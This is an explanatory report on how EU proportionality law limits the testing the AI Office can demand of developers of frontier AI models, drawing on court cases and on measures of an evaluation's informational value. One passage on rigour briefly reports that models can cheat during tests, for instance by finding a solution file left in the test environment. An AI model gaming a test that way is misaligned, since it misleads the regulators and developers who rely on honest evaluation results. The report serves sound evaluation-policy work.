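# Proportionality in AI evaluations: weighing what tests cost against what they reveal

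## What must AI developers test under EU law, and who checks?

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It places heavier duties on companies whose products carry more risk. Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must test whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on a power grid. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, checks whether they do this testing.

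EU law also limits what the AI Office may ask. Under the principle of proportionality, a public body may not impose a burden greater than its aim justifies. Lawyers and scientists have only begun to work out how much testing the AI Office can demand within that limit.

### The models that need testing

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. A large language model is the usual example. The same model may answer customers' questions in one product, write software in another and summarise medical notes in a third. In the Act, the company that puts such a model on the market is called the "provider"; "developer" is the plainer term.

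Every developer of a general-purpose model must produce certain documents, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The duty to test for large-scale danger applies only to models "with systemic risk". The law defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that rely on the model. A model that enables thousands of unskilled people to mount competent cyberattacks could pose a systemic risk, whereas a chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice does harm that is not systemic.

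High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

A model's capabilities are hard to establish before anyone has tested it, so the legislators added a rough stand-in, the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is legally presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion of these every second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25.

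The figure only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

The 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk duties may have to change. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety rules attached a statement to the text in July 2025. The statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon stop picking out the most advanced models, since some estimates put hundreds of models above it within a few years. The consolidated law of July 2026 still uses the same threshold.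 If the warning proves right, tests meant for about a dozen leading companies will also apply to companies with far less advanced models, where the same effort reveals less about large-scale danger.

### What an evaluation looks like

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do or what effects it has. Developers and outside testers mostly use four kinds:

- In a question set, testers put fixed questions to the model, on virology for example, and score its replies against an answer key.
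- In an agent task, testers give the model tools such as a browser or a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software.
- In red-teaming, testers take the part of an attacker and try to get harmful behaviour out of the model or to defeat its safeguards.
- In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and without it.

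Question sets and many agent tasks can run automatically, but red-teaming usually takes skilled people, and uplift studies need volunteers. The tests also differ in what they reveal. A high score on a virology quiz is evidence that a model has knowledge, while an uplift study gives direct evidence of whether that knowledge makes a person more capable.

Other methods are rarer. Researchers may build a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to have some flaw so that they can study it. Where the dangerous knowledge is classified, they may use a proxy test that stands in for it.

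### Testing by the developer

The Act can place the burden of testing on a developer in two ways, set out in different places, and the more important is the developer's own duty to test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

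Article 55 does not list the tests a developer must run, specify the number of questions, hours or testers, or set a score at which a model counts as safe. Someone has to decide what "state of the art" means for testing a particular model, and people can disagree about whether the resulting demands are excessive or inadequate.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns testing for systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the testing duty applies whether or not a developer signs. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may use other suitable methods to show that they comply with the law. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must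 show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including the danger that a model makes such weapons much easier for a newcomer to obtain;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, critical infrastructure among them;
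- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Besides these four risks, signatories must search methodically for other systemic risks their model might pose, including threats to fundamental rights. For each systemic risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They complete this process at least once before putting a model on the market, send the AI Office a report, and hold the model back if they find the risk unacceptable. Between full assessments, they may use lighter tests. Under the Code's preamble, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk.

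### Checking by the AI Office

The regulator is the other source of burden. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Legally, the Office is a function of the Commission, so the enforcement articles use both names. Those articles set out a roughly escalating series of steps.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents it has drawn up on its testing and any further information needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can prompt such a request, but only where access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks.

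*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk, in particular after the scientific panel has raised a formal alert. The AI Office must first consult the Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) or by further technical means, including source code.

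As a last step, the European Commission can act on the model itself. Under *Article 93*, it may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a developer reduce a risk, provided that an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 also lets the Commission make developers comply with their duties, but as worded this power covers only Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, and not the testing duty in Article 55. If the Commission thinks a developer has tested too little, it therefore seems to depend mainly on persuasion, requests for information, its own evaluation and the threat of a fine.

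The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A developer's burden depends on who does the testing. When the developer does its own testing under Article 55, it designs or buys the tests, supplies the computing power and pays the specialists who interpret the results. When the AI Office tests under Article 92, outsiders do most of that work, but the developer still has to give access to its model, answer questions and protect its secrets. Testing by the AI Office can also lead to more testing by the developer. If officials persuade the developer that its own evaluations fall short of Article 55, it pays for the next round.

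Developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025 for models released from that date on, while models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act that summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates. In the year before enforcement began, the AI Office collected information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of guidance for companies, the Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says that they will continue. It adds that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first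 requests for information*.

### Too little testing or too much

The AI Office can err by accepting too little testing or by demanding too much. Suppose a developer checks its model's hacking ability with a short written quiz. The model does poorly, the company releases it, and the AI Office sees no reason to object. But with tools and a few hours to work, the same model might be able to break into a real system, and the quiz would not have revealed this. If the AI Office instead insists on a months-long study of a model that a quick test would have cleared, the public is no safer, and the specialists who ran the study had no time for models that needed their attention.

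Those specialists are scarce on both sides. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole staff implementing the Act to 200, and they called the market for such talent extremely tight. A year later, shortly before enforcement began, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38. That team does not correspond exactly to either of those groups, but 38 people cannot examine every test of every model in depth.

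*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a policy article published in *Science* on 19 February 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to say how a regulator should choose. It grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened; the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) mentions one in April 2025. The participants found that nobody had a clear scientific method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues argue that without one, regulators rely on their own judgment, and the outcome may be "insufficiently protective or unduly burdensome".

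Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The others include researchers from the RAND Corporation, Johns Hopkins University and the Polytechnic University of Valencia, and from organisations with a professional interest in AI testing, such as SaferAI, Apart Research and Irregular. One author, Dan Lahav, declares an equity stake in Irregular, which tests the security of AI models.

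Mougan and colleagues define the three parts of the EU's proportionality test for AI evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator at least a minimum amount of information about the risk in question (its "informational value"). It is necessary if no other evaluation would be at least as informative with a lower burden, which includes both the resources a test uses and its interference with the developer's business. It is balanced unless the burden clearly outweighs the informational value, in which case a lighter, less informative test may be better. To avoid misjudgments, they suggest starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more demanding ones if the early results are worrying or unclear.

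They do not claim to offer a procedure that an official could simply apply. The article lists as open research problems how much information is the minimum, when two tests count as equally informative, and how to make tests less burdensome without learning less from them. It also covers only the evaluations that developers must carry out, not those that the AI Office has the power to run itself.

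The paper is not official policy either. Its authors write in a personal capacity, and the European Commission says the paper does not represent the AI Office's views or commit the Office to anything, though it calls the paper a significant contribution by the Office's staff. A developer who objects to a demand for testing could hold the AI Office to the legal principle from which the authors derive their three steps, but not to the steps as written.

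## What does EU law count as a proportionate demand?

The limit on what the AI Office may demand comes from the Treaty on European Union, which ranks above the AI Act. Article 5(4) of the treaty bars EU institutions from going further than necessary to achieve the treaties' aims. The provision is short, and judges have supplied most of its meaning. In *Gauweiler*, a 2015 judgment on central banking, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, restated its usual rule that a measure must be appropriate for reaching a legitimate aim and must not go beyond what is necessary to reach it. The court also considered whether the measure's disadvantages were out of proportion to that aim.

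These are the steps that Mougan and colleagues call suitable, necessary and balanced. Galetta (2021) traces the structure to a 1958 ruling on pharmacies by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

### Suitable, necessary, balanced

Suppose an authority suspects that a toymaker's paint contains lead. A laboratory analysis of the paint is a suitable demand, because it helps to settle whether the toys are poisonous. A drop test would be unsuitable, because it measures the toys' sturdiness, which has no bearing on lead. The authority must also be consistent. If it demands an analysis of the red paint but ignores yellow paint from the same supplier, it will struggle to explain what aim it is pursuing.

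A demand is necessary if no lighter measure would work equally well. If a scraping from one toy per batch reveals as much as grinding up 500 toys, the authority may ask only for the scraping. But the toymaker cannot avoid the laboratory analysis by offering a cheap swab kit that misses low levels of lead, because the kit does not work as well.

Balance concerns whether the extra certainty justifies the burden. The authority might want to find traces a hundred times below any level known to harm a child, when the only method sensitive enough costs more than the toymaker earns in a year. The method is suitable and nothing cheaper would do as well, but the burden is plainly excessive. The excess has to be plain because the authority does not have to prove that benefits exceed costs.

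The necessity step is weaker than it sounds, because it compares only equally informative tests. If a regulator wants very high certainty about a model's hacking ability, few alternatives will be as informative as its preferred evaluation, so almost any demanding test will pass as necessary. Whether the regulator needed that much certainty is a question for the balancing step, where the law's guidance is least precise.

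### How closely judges check technical decisions

EU judges do not redo a regulator's technical work. Mougan and colleagues support this point with a case about a Japanese electron microscope, which the Technical University of Munich imported between 1979 and 1981 for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a European manufacturer made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs demanded 31,110 marks in duty, and the European Commission agreed because it had decided that an instrument made by Philips was equivalent.

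In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal", or room for its own judgment, in complex technical evaluations. Mougan and colleagues quote the court's sentence on this power. In the next paragraph of the judgment, the court requires the Commission in return to examine every relevant aspect of the case carefully and impartially, let the affected party make its views known, and give adequate reasons.

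The Commission lost on all three counts. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information. But nothing showed that these experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to address the group, although it knew best what its research required. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court declared the decision invalid without ruling on whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

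The AI Office would be open to the same criticism if it demanded a test of a model's usefulness for biological weapons on the advice of machine-learning specialists alone. It would also need advice from experts in biology, and it would have to consider the developer's account of how the model works and who can use it.

The two later cases show how much freedom an institution has once it meets these duties. *Gauweiler* concerned the European Central Bank's 2012 announcement that it was prepared to buy the government bonds of certain euro countries in difficulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the bank "broad discretion" because the programme involved technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments, and it looked only for a "manifest error of assessment". Disagreement among experts about the bank's economic analysis was not enough to overturn it. The bank had to apply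 its expertise "with all care and accuracy", but its reasons did not have to cover every relevant point of fact and law.

The programme's limits also helped the central bank's case. The bank could buy only bonds issued by countries that were in an economic adjustment programme and had regained access to the bond market. It would concentrate on bonds maturing within three years and stop buying once it had achieved its aim. For those reasons the Court found that the programme did not go manifestly beyond what was necessary.

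*Weiss*, decided in 2018, concerned a much larger programme, under which the euro area's central banks had bought about €1.5 trillion of bonds by May 2017. The judges asked whether a lighter measure would have been enough. It was "not apparent" that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as effectively and as fast, according to *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Central Bank had compared the alternatives in writing beforehand. Its decision, quoted in the Court's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), recorded that interest rates could go no lower and that buying private assets had given "measurable, but insufficient" help.

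*Balancing competences*, a study of the case law, calls this standard "rather deferential". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court thought it far too lenient. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 05 May 2020* (2020), the court said that the central bank had "neither assessed nor substantiated" the proportionality of its purchases, and called the EU court's review "not comprehensible". It held that both the bank and the EU court had exceeded their powers.

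More documentation largely settled the matter. According to *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy making*, the bank discussed the programme's proportionality at its June 2020 meeting and allowed Germany's central bank to share confidential papers with the German government and parliament. In July the parliament said it was satisfied.

Judges defer to experts because judges are badly placed to redo a complex assessment in hindsight. The objection is that deference lets an institution pass the proportionality test merely by asserting that it weighed the alternatives. On either view, a good written record protects the regulator. If the AI Office insists on a long agent task to test a model's hacking ability, it should record which shorter tests it considered and why it would have learned less about that model from each. It should also record the developer's objections and its own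 answers. A court that finds such a record is unlikely to replace the Office's view of the tests with its own.

That protection covers only technical judgments. Judges examine for themselves whether the AI Office had the legal power to make the demand and whether it gave the developer a hearing.

### What a developer could challenge

A developer that thinks it faces too much testing could challenge the Act, a particular decision or an official interpretation of the Code of Practice. Its chances of success depend greatly on which it challenges.

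A company can rarely challenge an EU law such as the AI Act directly, because it must show that the law affects it individually and must sue within about two months of publication. For the original AI Act, that period ended in 2024. The company can still argue in a national court that the law is invalid, and that court can refer the question to the EU courts in Luxembourg. *Gauweiler* confirms that a genuine dispute is enough for such a referral, even if no national measure has yet implemented the law.

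Challengers have used both routes against a recent EU directive that makes producers of medicines and cosmetics pay at least 80 percent of the cost of removing tiny pollutants from sewage. According to EU Law Radar, a site that follows EU cases, the EU courts dismissed the industry's direct actions as inadmissible, but an Irish court has since referred the question of the directive's validity to them. In Poland's parallel case, an Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the Court, has proposed annulling the core of the scheme.

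A Commission decision that demands access to a model is much easier to challenge in court. Anyone can ask the General Court, which ranks just below the Court of Justice, to annul a binding decision that an EU institution has addressed to them. A demand for access backed by the threat of a fine would probably count as such a decision, although no developer could have received one before August 2026. If the Commission then fined the developer, the judges could review the fine without their usual restraint, because Article 101 of the Act allows them to cancel, reduce or increase it.

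The developer could also rely on Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. This is in effect a necessity test, because the Office must first try requesting information, which is less of a burden on the developer than opening a model to outsiders. If officials demanded access to check a company's cyber testing without first asking for the test reports, the company would have a strong case against the demand.

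No such condition applies when the purpose is to investigate a systemic risk. The treaty principle still applies, so a developer could argue that its documents would have answered the question, but it would have to rely on that general principle, with no specific provision in the Act to cite. The same is true of disputes over how deep the access should be, on which the Commission added more detailed rules in 2026.

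An official's reading of the Code is the hardest thing for a developer to challenge in court. The Code is voluntary, so a letter from the AI Office telling a signatory that it has misunderstood the Code's testing chapter does not by itself change the company's legal obligations, and courts annul only acts that do. The developer can ignore the letter and show compliance in another way. If the Commission later fines it for breaching Article 55, the developer can contest the Commission's view of the law when it challenges the fine.

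### Tests that the EU demands of chemical companies

EU courts have ruled on demands to test chemicals, but not yet on a demand to test an AI model. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it, a rule known as "no data, no market". More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, on the reasoning that people and wildlife have more contact with substances sold in bulk. Companies may test on vertebrates only when there is no other solution.

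The European Chemicals Agency can also ask for more than the standard data if it suspects a particular danger. It did so for triclosan, an antibacterial preservative used in cosmetics. In September 2014 the agency told the manufacturer, BASF Grenzach, to run three tests. These would measure how long triclosan lasts in cold fresh water and sea water, look for damage to brain development in rats, and follow the sexual development of fish. The agency also wanted existing information on effects on the heart and blood vessels.

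The dispute reached the EU judges as the General Court's *BASF Grenzach GmbH v European Chemicals Agency* (2019), and the company lost. The judgment sets out what the agency has to establish for a request to be necessary:

- the substance poses a potential risk to health or the environment;
- that risk needs clarifying;
- there is a realistic possibility that the information will lead to better measures against the risk.

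BASF Grenzach argued that the agency had not shown triclosan to be toxic to the brain. The General Court answered that the agency did not have to, partly because REACH rests on the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before they can prove harm. Requiring proof of danger before a test would defeat its purpose.

The company also argued that rats were the wrong animals because their thyroid works differently from the human thyroid. This argument concerned suitability, which required the agency to show that the rat study would yield useful information about people. The General Court treated the matter as a highly complex scientific one on which the agency had broad discretion. The judges said that test animals always differ from humans in some way, so the company had to show that this difference made the results irrelevant. They found that the agency's Board of Appeal, an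 internal review body, had misreported one of the agency's findings on the point, but they let the decision stand because other reasons supported it.

BASF Grenzach did win on the heart data before the Board of Appeal. It had argued in detail that the agency relied on a single study, which used artificially high doses and a form of exposure unlike how people encounter triclosan. On the three tests, it had mostly cited studies that it interpreted differently from the agency, without explaining why the agency's reasons were wrong, and it had proposed no suitable alternative to the rat study.

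### What carries over to AI

If judges treat AI models the same way, the AI Office will need only a reasoned suspicion that a model can help someone build a weapon, based for instance on high scores in a virology quiz, before it asks for a serious test of that ability. But it will have to say what the result might change. A costly study of the danger would be hard to defend if the developer had already committed to the strictest safeguards whatever the outcome.

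Developers can learn from the triclosan case too. Simply calling an evaluation excessive is unlikely to succeed. They would have a stronger argument if they showed that the test measures the wrong thing for their model, or proposed a cheaper test with evidence that it reveals as much.

REACH also offers an example of testing in stages. The General Court's judgment in *Nouryon Industrial Chemicals and Others v Commission* (2023) concerned dimethyl ether, a propellant for aerosols. The Commission had ordered studies on rabbits and rats but told the companies to run a smaller preliminary study before the rat study. The preliminary results would determine whether the main study had to include extra groups of animals to examine effects on development. An AI regulator could likewise make the more demanding part of an evaluation depend on the result of a less demanding part.

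The AI Act lacks other features of the chemicals system. The chemicals agency can order a company to carry out a specific test, but the AI Office apparently cannot, because the Commission's power to make developers comply does not cover the testing duty in Article 55. The Act also has no steps like the tonnage bands. Every model classed as posing systemic risk carries the same duty to evaluate, whether its developer has barely crossed the threshold or leads the field, and any adjustment has to come from the Code or from case-by-case judgment.

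AI developers also lack an equivalent of the chemicals agency's Board of Appeal. In *For the first time, the General Court rules on decisions*, the European Chemicals Agency explains that this board can examine scientific questions more intensively than EU judges do, and that an appeal to it automatically suspends the agency's demand. The companies in the dimethyl ether case complained that they had lost both advantages because the Commission, not the agency, had taken the final decision. AI developers must go straight to a court that looks for manifest errors, and they normally have to comply while they wait, unless they persuade a judge that a suspension is urgent. BASF Grenzach tried to persuade a judge of this in 2017 and failed.

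The General Court ruled on the triclosan tests five years after the agency demanded them. The tests were still worth doing because the molecule had not changed. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in five years, so a judgment on how much testing the old model needed would come too late to help either side, except as a precedent. A developer's practical protection therefore comes mostly from the hearing and the reasons it receives before the AI Office decides.

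Speed also affects the tests themselves. For triclosan, the agency could cite numbered guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose test methods laboratories around the world follow. The parties argued in court about whether triclosan warranted a rat study, but a method for conducting one already existed. AI has few standard tests of this kind, and a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year. The AI Office will often have to defend its method as well as its demand, and show from scratch that the evaluation provides reliable evidence about the risk.

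## When does an evaluation tell a regulator enough to be worth requiring?

An evaluation is unsuitable if its result would leave the regulator about as uncertain as before, even if it is cheap, quick and well run. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether an evaluation reaches the minimum informational value: it should be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. Each is a matter of degree and affects how far a result should move the regulator's estimate of how likely a model is to be dangerous.

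### What a result is worth

Suppose the AI Office thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, meaning it could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A test flags 90 percent of dangerous models (its detection rate) and 20 percent of harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Among 1,000 models like this one, about 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. The test would flag 90 of the dangerous models and 180 of the harmless ones, so a flag raises the chance of danger to 90 in 270, or 33 percent. It would clear the other 730 models, including 10 dangerous ones, so a clean result lowers the chance to 1.4 percent.

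The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If P is the chance of danger before the test, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance of danger after a flag is:

P × d / (P × d + (1 − P) × f)

A saturated test is so easy that nearly every current model gets a high score. Such a test might flag 98 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it flags 953 models, of which 98 are dangerous. A flag therefore raises the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 10.3 percent. A clean result would lower the estimate to 4.3 percent, but fewer than one model in twenty would get one.

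A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a test is useful, because the saturated test catches a larger share of dangerous models than the useful one does. The ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate is a better measure of how informative a flag is. That ratio is 4.5 for the useful test and 1.03 for the saturated one.

The starting estimate matters too. For a model far behind the leaders, with perhaps a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, a flag from the useful test raises the estimate to only about 4 percent.

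These rates are invented. A hospital can measure a blood test's accuracy on patients with confirmed diagnoses, but a regulator has no large collection of AI models known to be dangerous or harmless. Researchers could build some, as they do with model organisms, but a model given a flaw deliberately may behave differently from one that acquired it in ordinary training. For now, a regulator has to judge the two rates indirectly, and the four criteria help with that.

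### Does the test resemble the danger?

A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions in which the model would do harm. For hacking, Mougan and colleagues mention noisy inputs, incomplete information and the human factor. A model that finds a flaw in a tidy practice program may fail in a company's network, where the documentation is out of date and an administrator may notice the intrusion. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* similarly says that tests of products built on AI models should reflect the setting and the way real users behave.

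To check how realistic a test is, a regulator could ask the developer to list how it differs from real conditions and to say whether each difference makes the task easier or harder. If the test is easier than reality, a model's failure is reassuring but its success proves little. For example, one of the hacking tests that Mougan and colleagues discuss shows the model the stretch of code where the testers planted a flaw. A success is alarming when the test is harder than reality, such as when the model has no internet access, but a failure then proves little.

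*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a real failure in medicine, where the performance of software for reading X-rays varied from one hospital to another. Such software can do well on a benchmark by relying on cues that have nothing to do with the disease. Randomly splitting a single dataset into training and test parts does not expose the problem, because both parts contain the same cues.

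A specific evaluation measures something that matters to the risk under assessment. The classic failure, which Mukundan and colleagues cite, was to use spending on patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Some patients have poor access to doctors, so less money goes to their care even when they are just as ill as other patients. The spending figures could be accurate and still understate these patients' needs.

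A virology quiz can mislead a regulator in the same way if the risk depends mostly on whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work that keeps going wrong. Evaluators are often tempted to choose the quiz. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns that automatic grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score over those evaluators want to measure.

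A regulator can check specificity by asking which step of the risk scenario the test covers, and whether it measures the model's ability at that step or only something related. If the link is indirect, NAAIMES recommends backing it with evidence from threat models, actual use and subject experts. A developer that cannot name the step probably chose the test because it was available.

### Too easy or too hard

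A sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in performance. An evaluation can lose its sensitivity quickly, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take a specialist several days. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero on Tier 4 in July 2025, and the best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3 percent.

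In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. By then AI models had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. But these changes explain only a small part of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model could still have scored 62 percent on the old version.

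An official who required Tier 4 in mid-2025 would have chosen an excellent test of advanced mathematics, but 14 months later the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models. A requirement that specifies how informative an evaluation must be will stay useful longer than one that names a particular test.

A test can also be too hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 math problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four scored zero. Any success is remarkable, but the zeros do not show which of the four models is strongest, or whether any of them has improved since its last version.

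A regulator can check a test's sensitivity by asking for the scores of several models that differ clearly in ability, including the developer's previous model. If the scores bunch near the top or bottom, the test will not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one that is nearly as capable.

### Can a second team get the same score?

A rigorous evaluation should measure what its designers intended, and a competent team that repeats it should get a similar result. Developers often report a model's success rate on a single try, which can hide a good deal of inconsistency.

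In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five models averaged 86 percent.

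A model that is right 99 percent of the time will get all of 16 independent attempts right only 85 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the 18 models, about half of the lost marks came from questions that a model missed every time, and the other half came from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

The scoring rule also affects sensitivity. All 18 models scored at least 98.5 percent when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough, so the exam is saturated under that rule. When all 16 attempts had to be correct, their scores on the same questions ranged from 19 to 92 percent.

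A regulator should choose a scoring rule based on how the harm would occur. An attacker looking for a software flaw can keep trying until something works, so one success in 16 tries may be enough to do damage. A safeguard against requests for help with a nerve agent has to work every time. Single-try accuracy is a poor measure of both the chance of at least one success and the chance of no failures over many tries.

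Wrong answer keys are a more basic failure of rigour. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them. A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on them, so a regulator would underestimate its ability.

Other faults push scores up. *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs that problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had leaked into models' training data. A high score on leaked problems may show only that a model remembers the answers. Models can also cheat during the test, for instance by finding a solution file left in the test environment. NAAIMES recommends isolating that environment and scanning the transcripts.

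A regulator can check how rigorous an evaluation was without repeating all of it. It can ask for the results of repeated runs, have an independent expert work through a sample of the answer key, and read some transcripts, particularly those of failed or surprising runs.

### How the number of tasks limits precision

A score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of the score is:

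√(p(1 − p) / n)

In roughly 95 percent of cases the true figure lies within two standard errors of the score. For a model that solves half of its tasks, the formula gives these margins:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | Range that probably contains the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 30 to 70 percent |
| 100 | 5 points | 40 to 60 percent |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 45 to 55 percent |

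Halving the sampling error in a score takes four times as many tasks. That is easy with multiple-choice questions but hard with agent tasks, because each one may take days to design and hours to run.

FrontierMath shows how much uncertainty a small test can leave. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. This 30-point gap is the opposite of what an unfair advantage would predict, but it was not statistically significant. With so few problems, the margins of error are about 16 points either way for the 28 and 22 points for the 20.

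The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but similar tasks add less information. For the weakest model in Humanity's First Exam, the formula gives a margin of 3.9 points, while Kelly and colleagues report 4.4 after allowing for the similarity of the variants.

The formula also fails when a model solves no tasks, because it then gives an error of zero. A developer that reports a score of 0 out of 20 on agent tasks has not shown that its model is incapable, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. A model with that rate would fail all 20 tasks about 5 percent of the time.

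### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. They can give it more time to reason, better instructions, more attempts, or software that lets it use tools and check its own work. If an attacker would put in more effort than the testers did, the test understates the danger.

The test set-up can greatly change a model's score. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, with the standard set-up and nearly 100 percent with a custom one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher score as 99.9 percent. A regulator that saw only the standard result would have concluded that the model still failed more than a third of the test.

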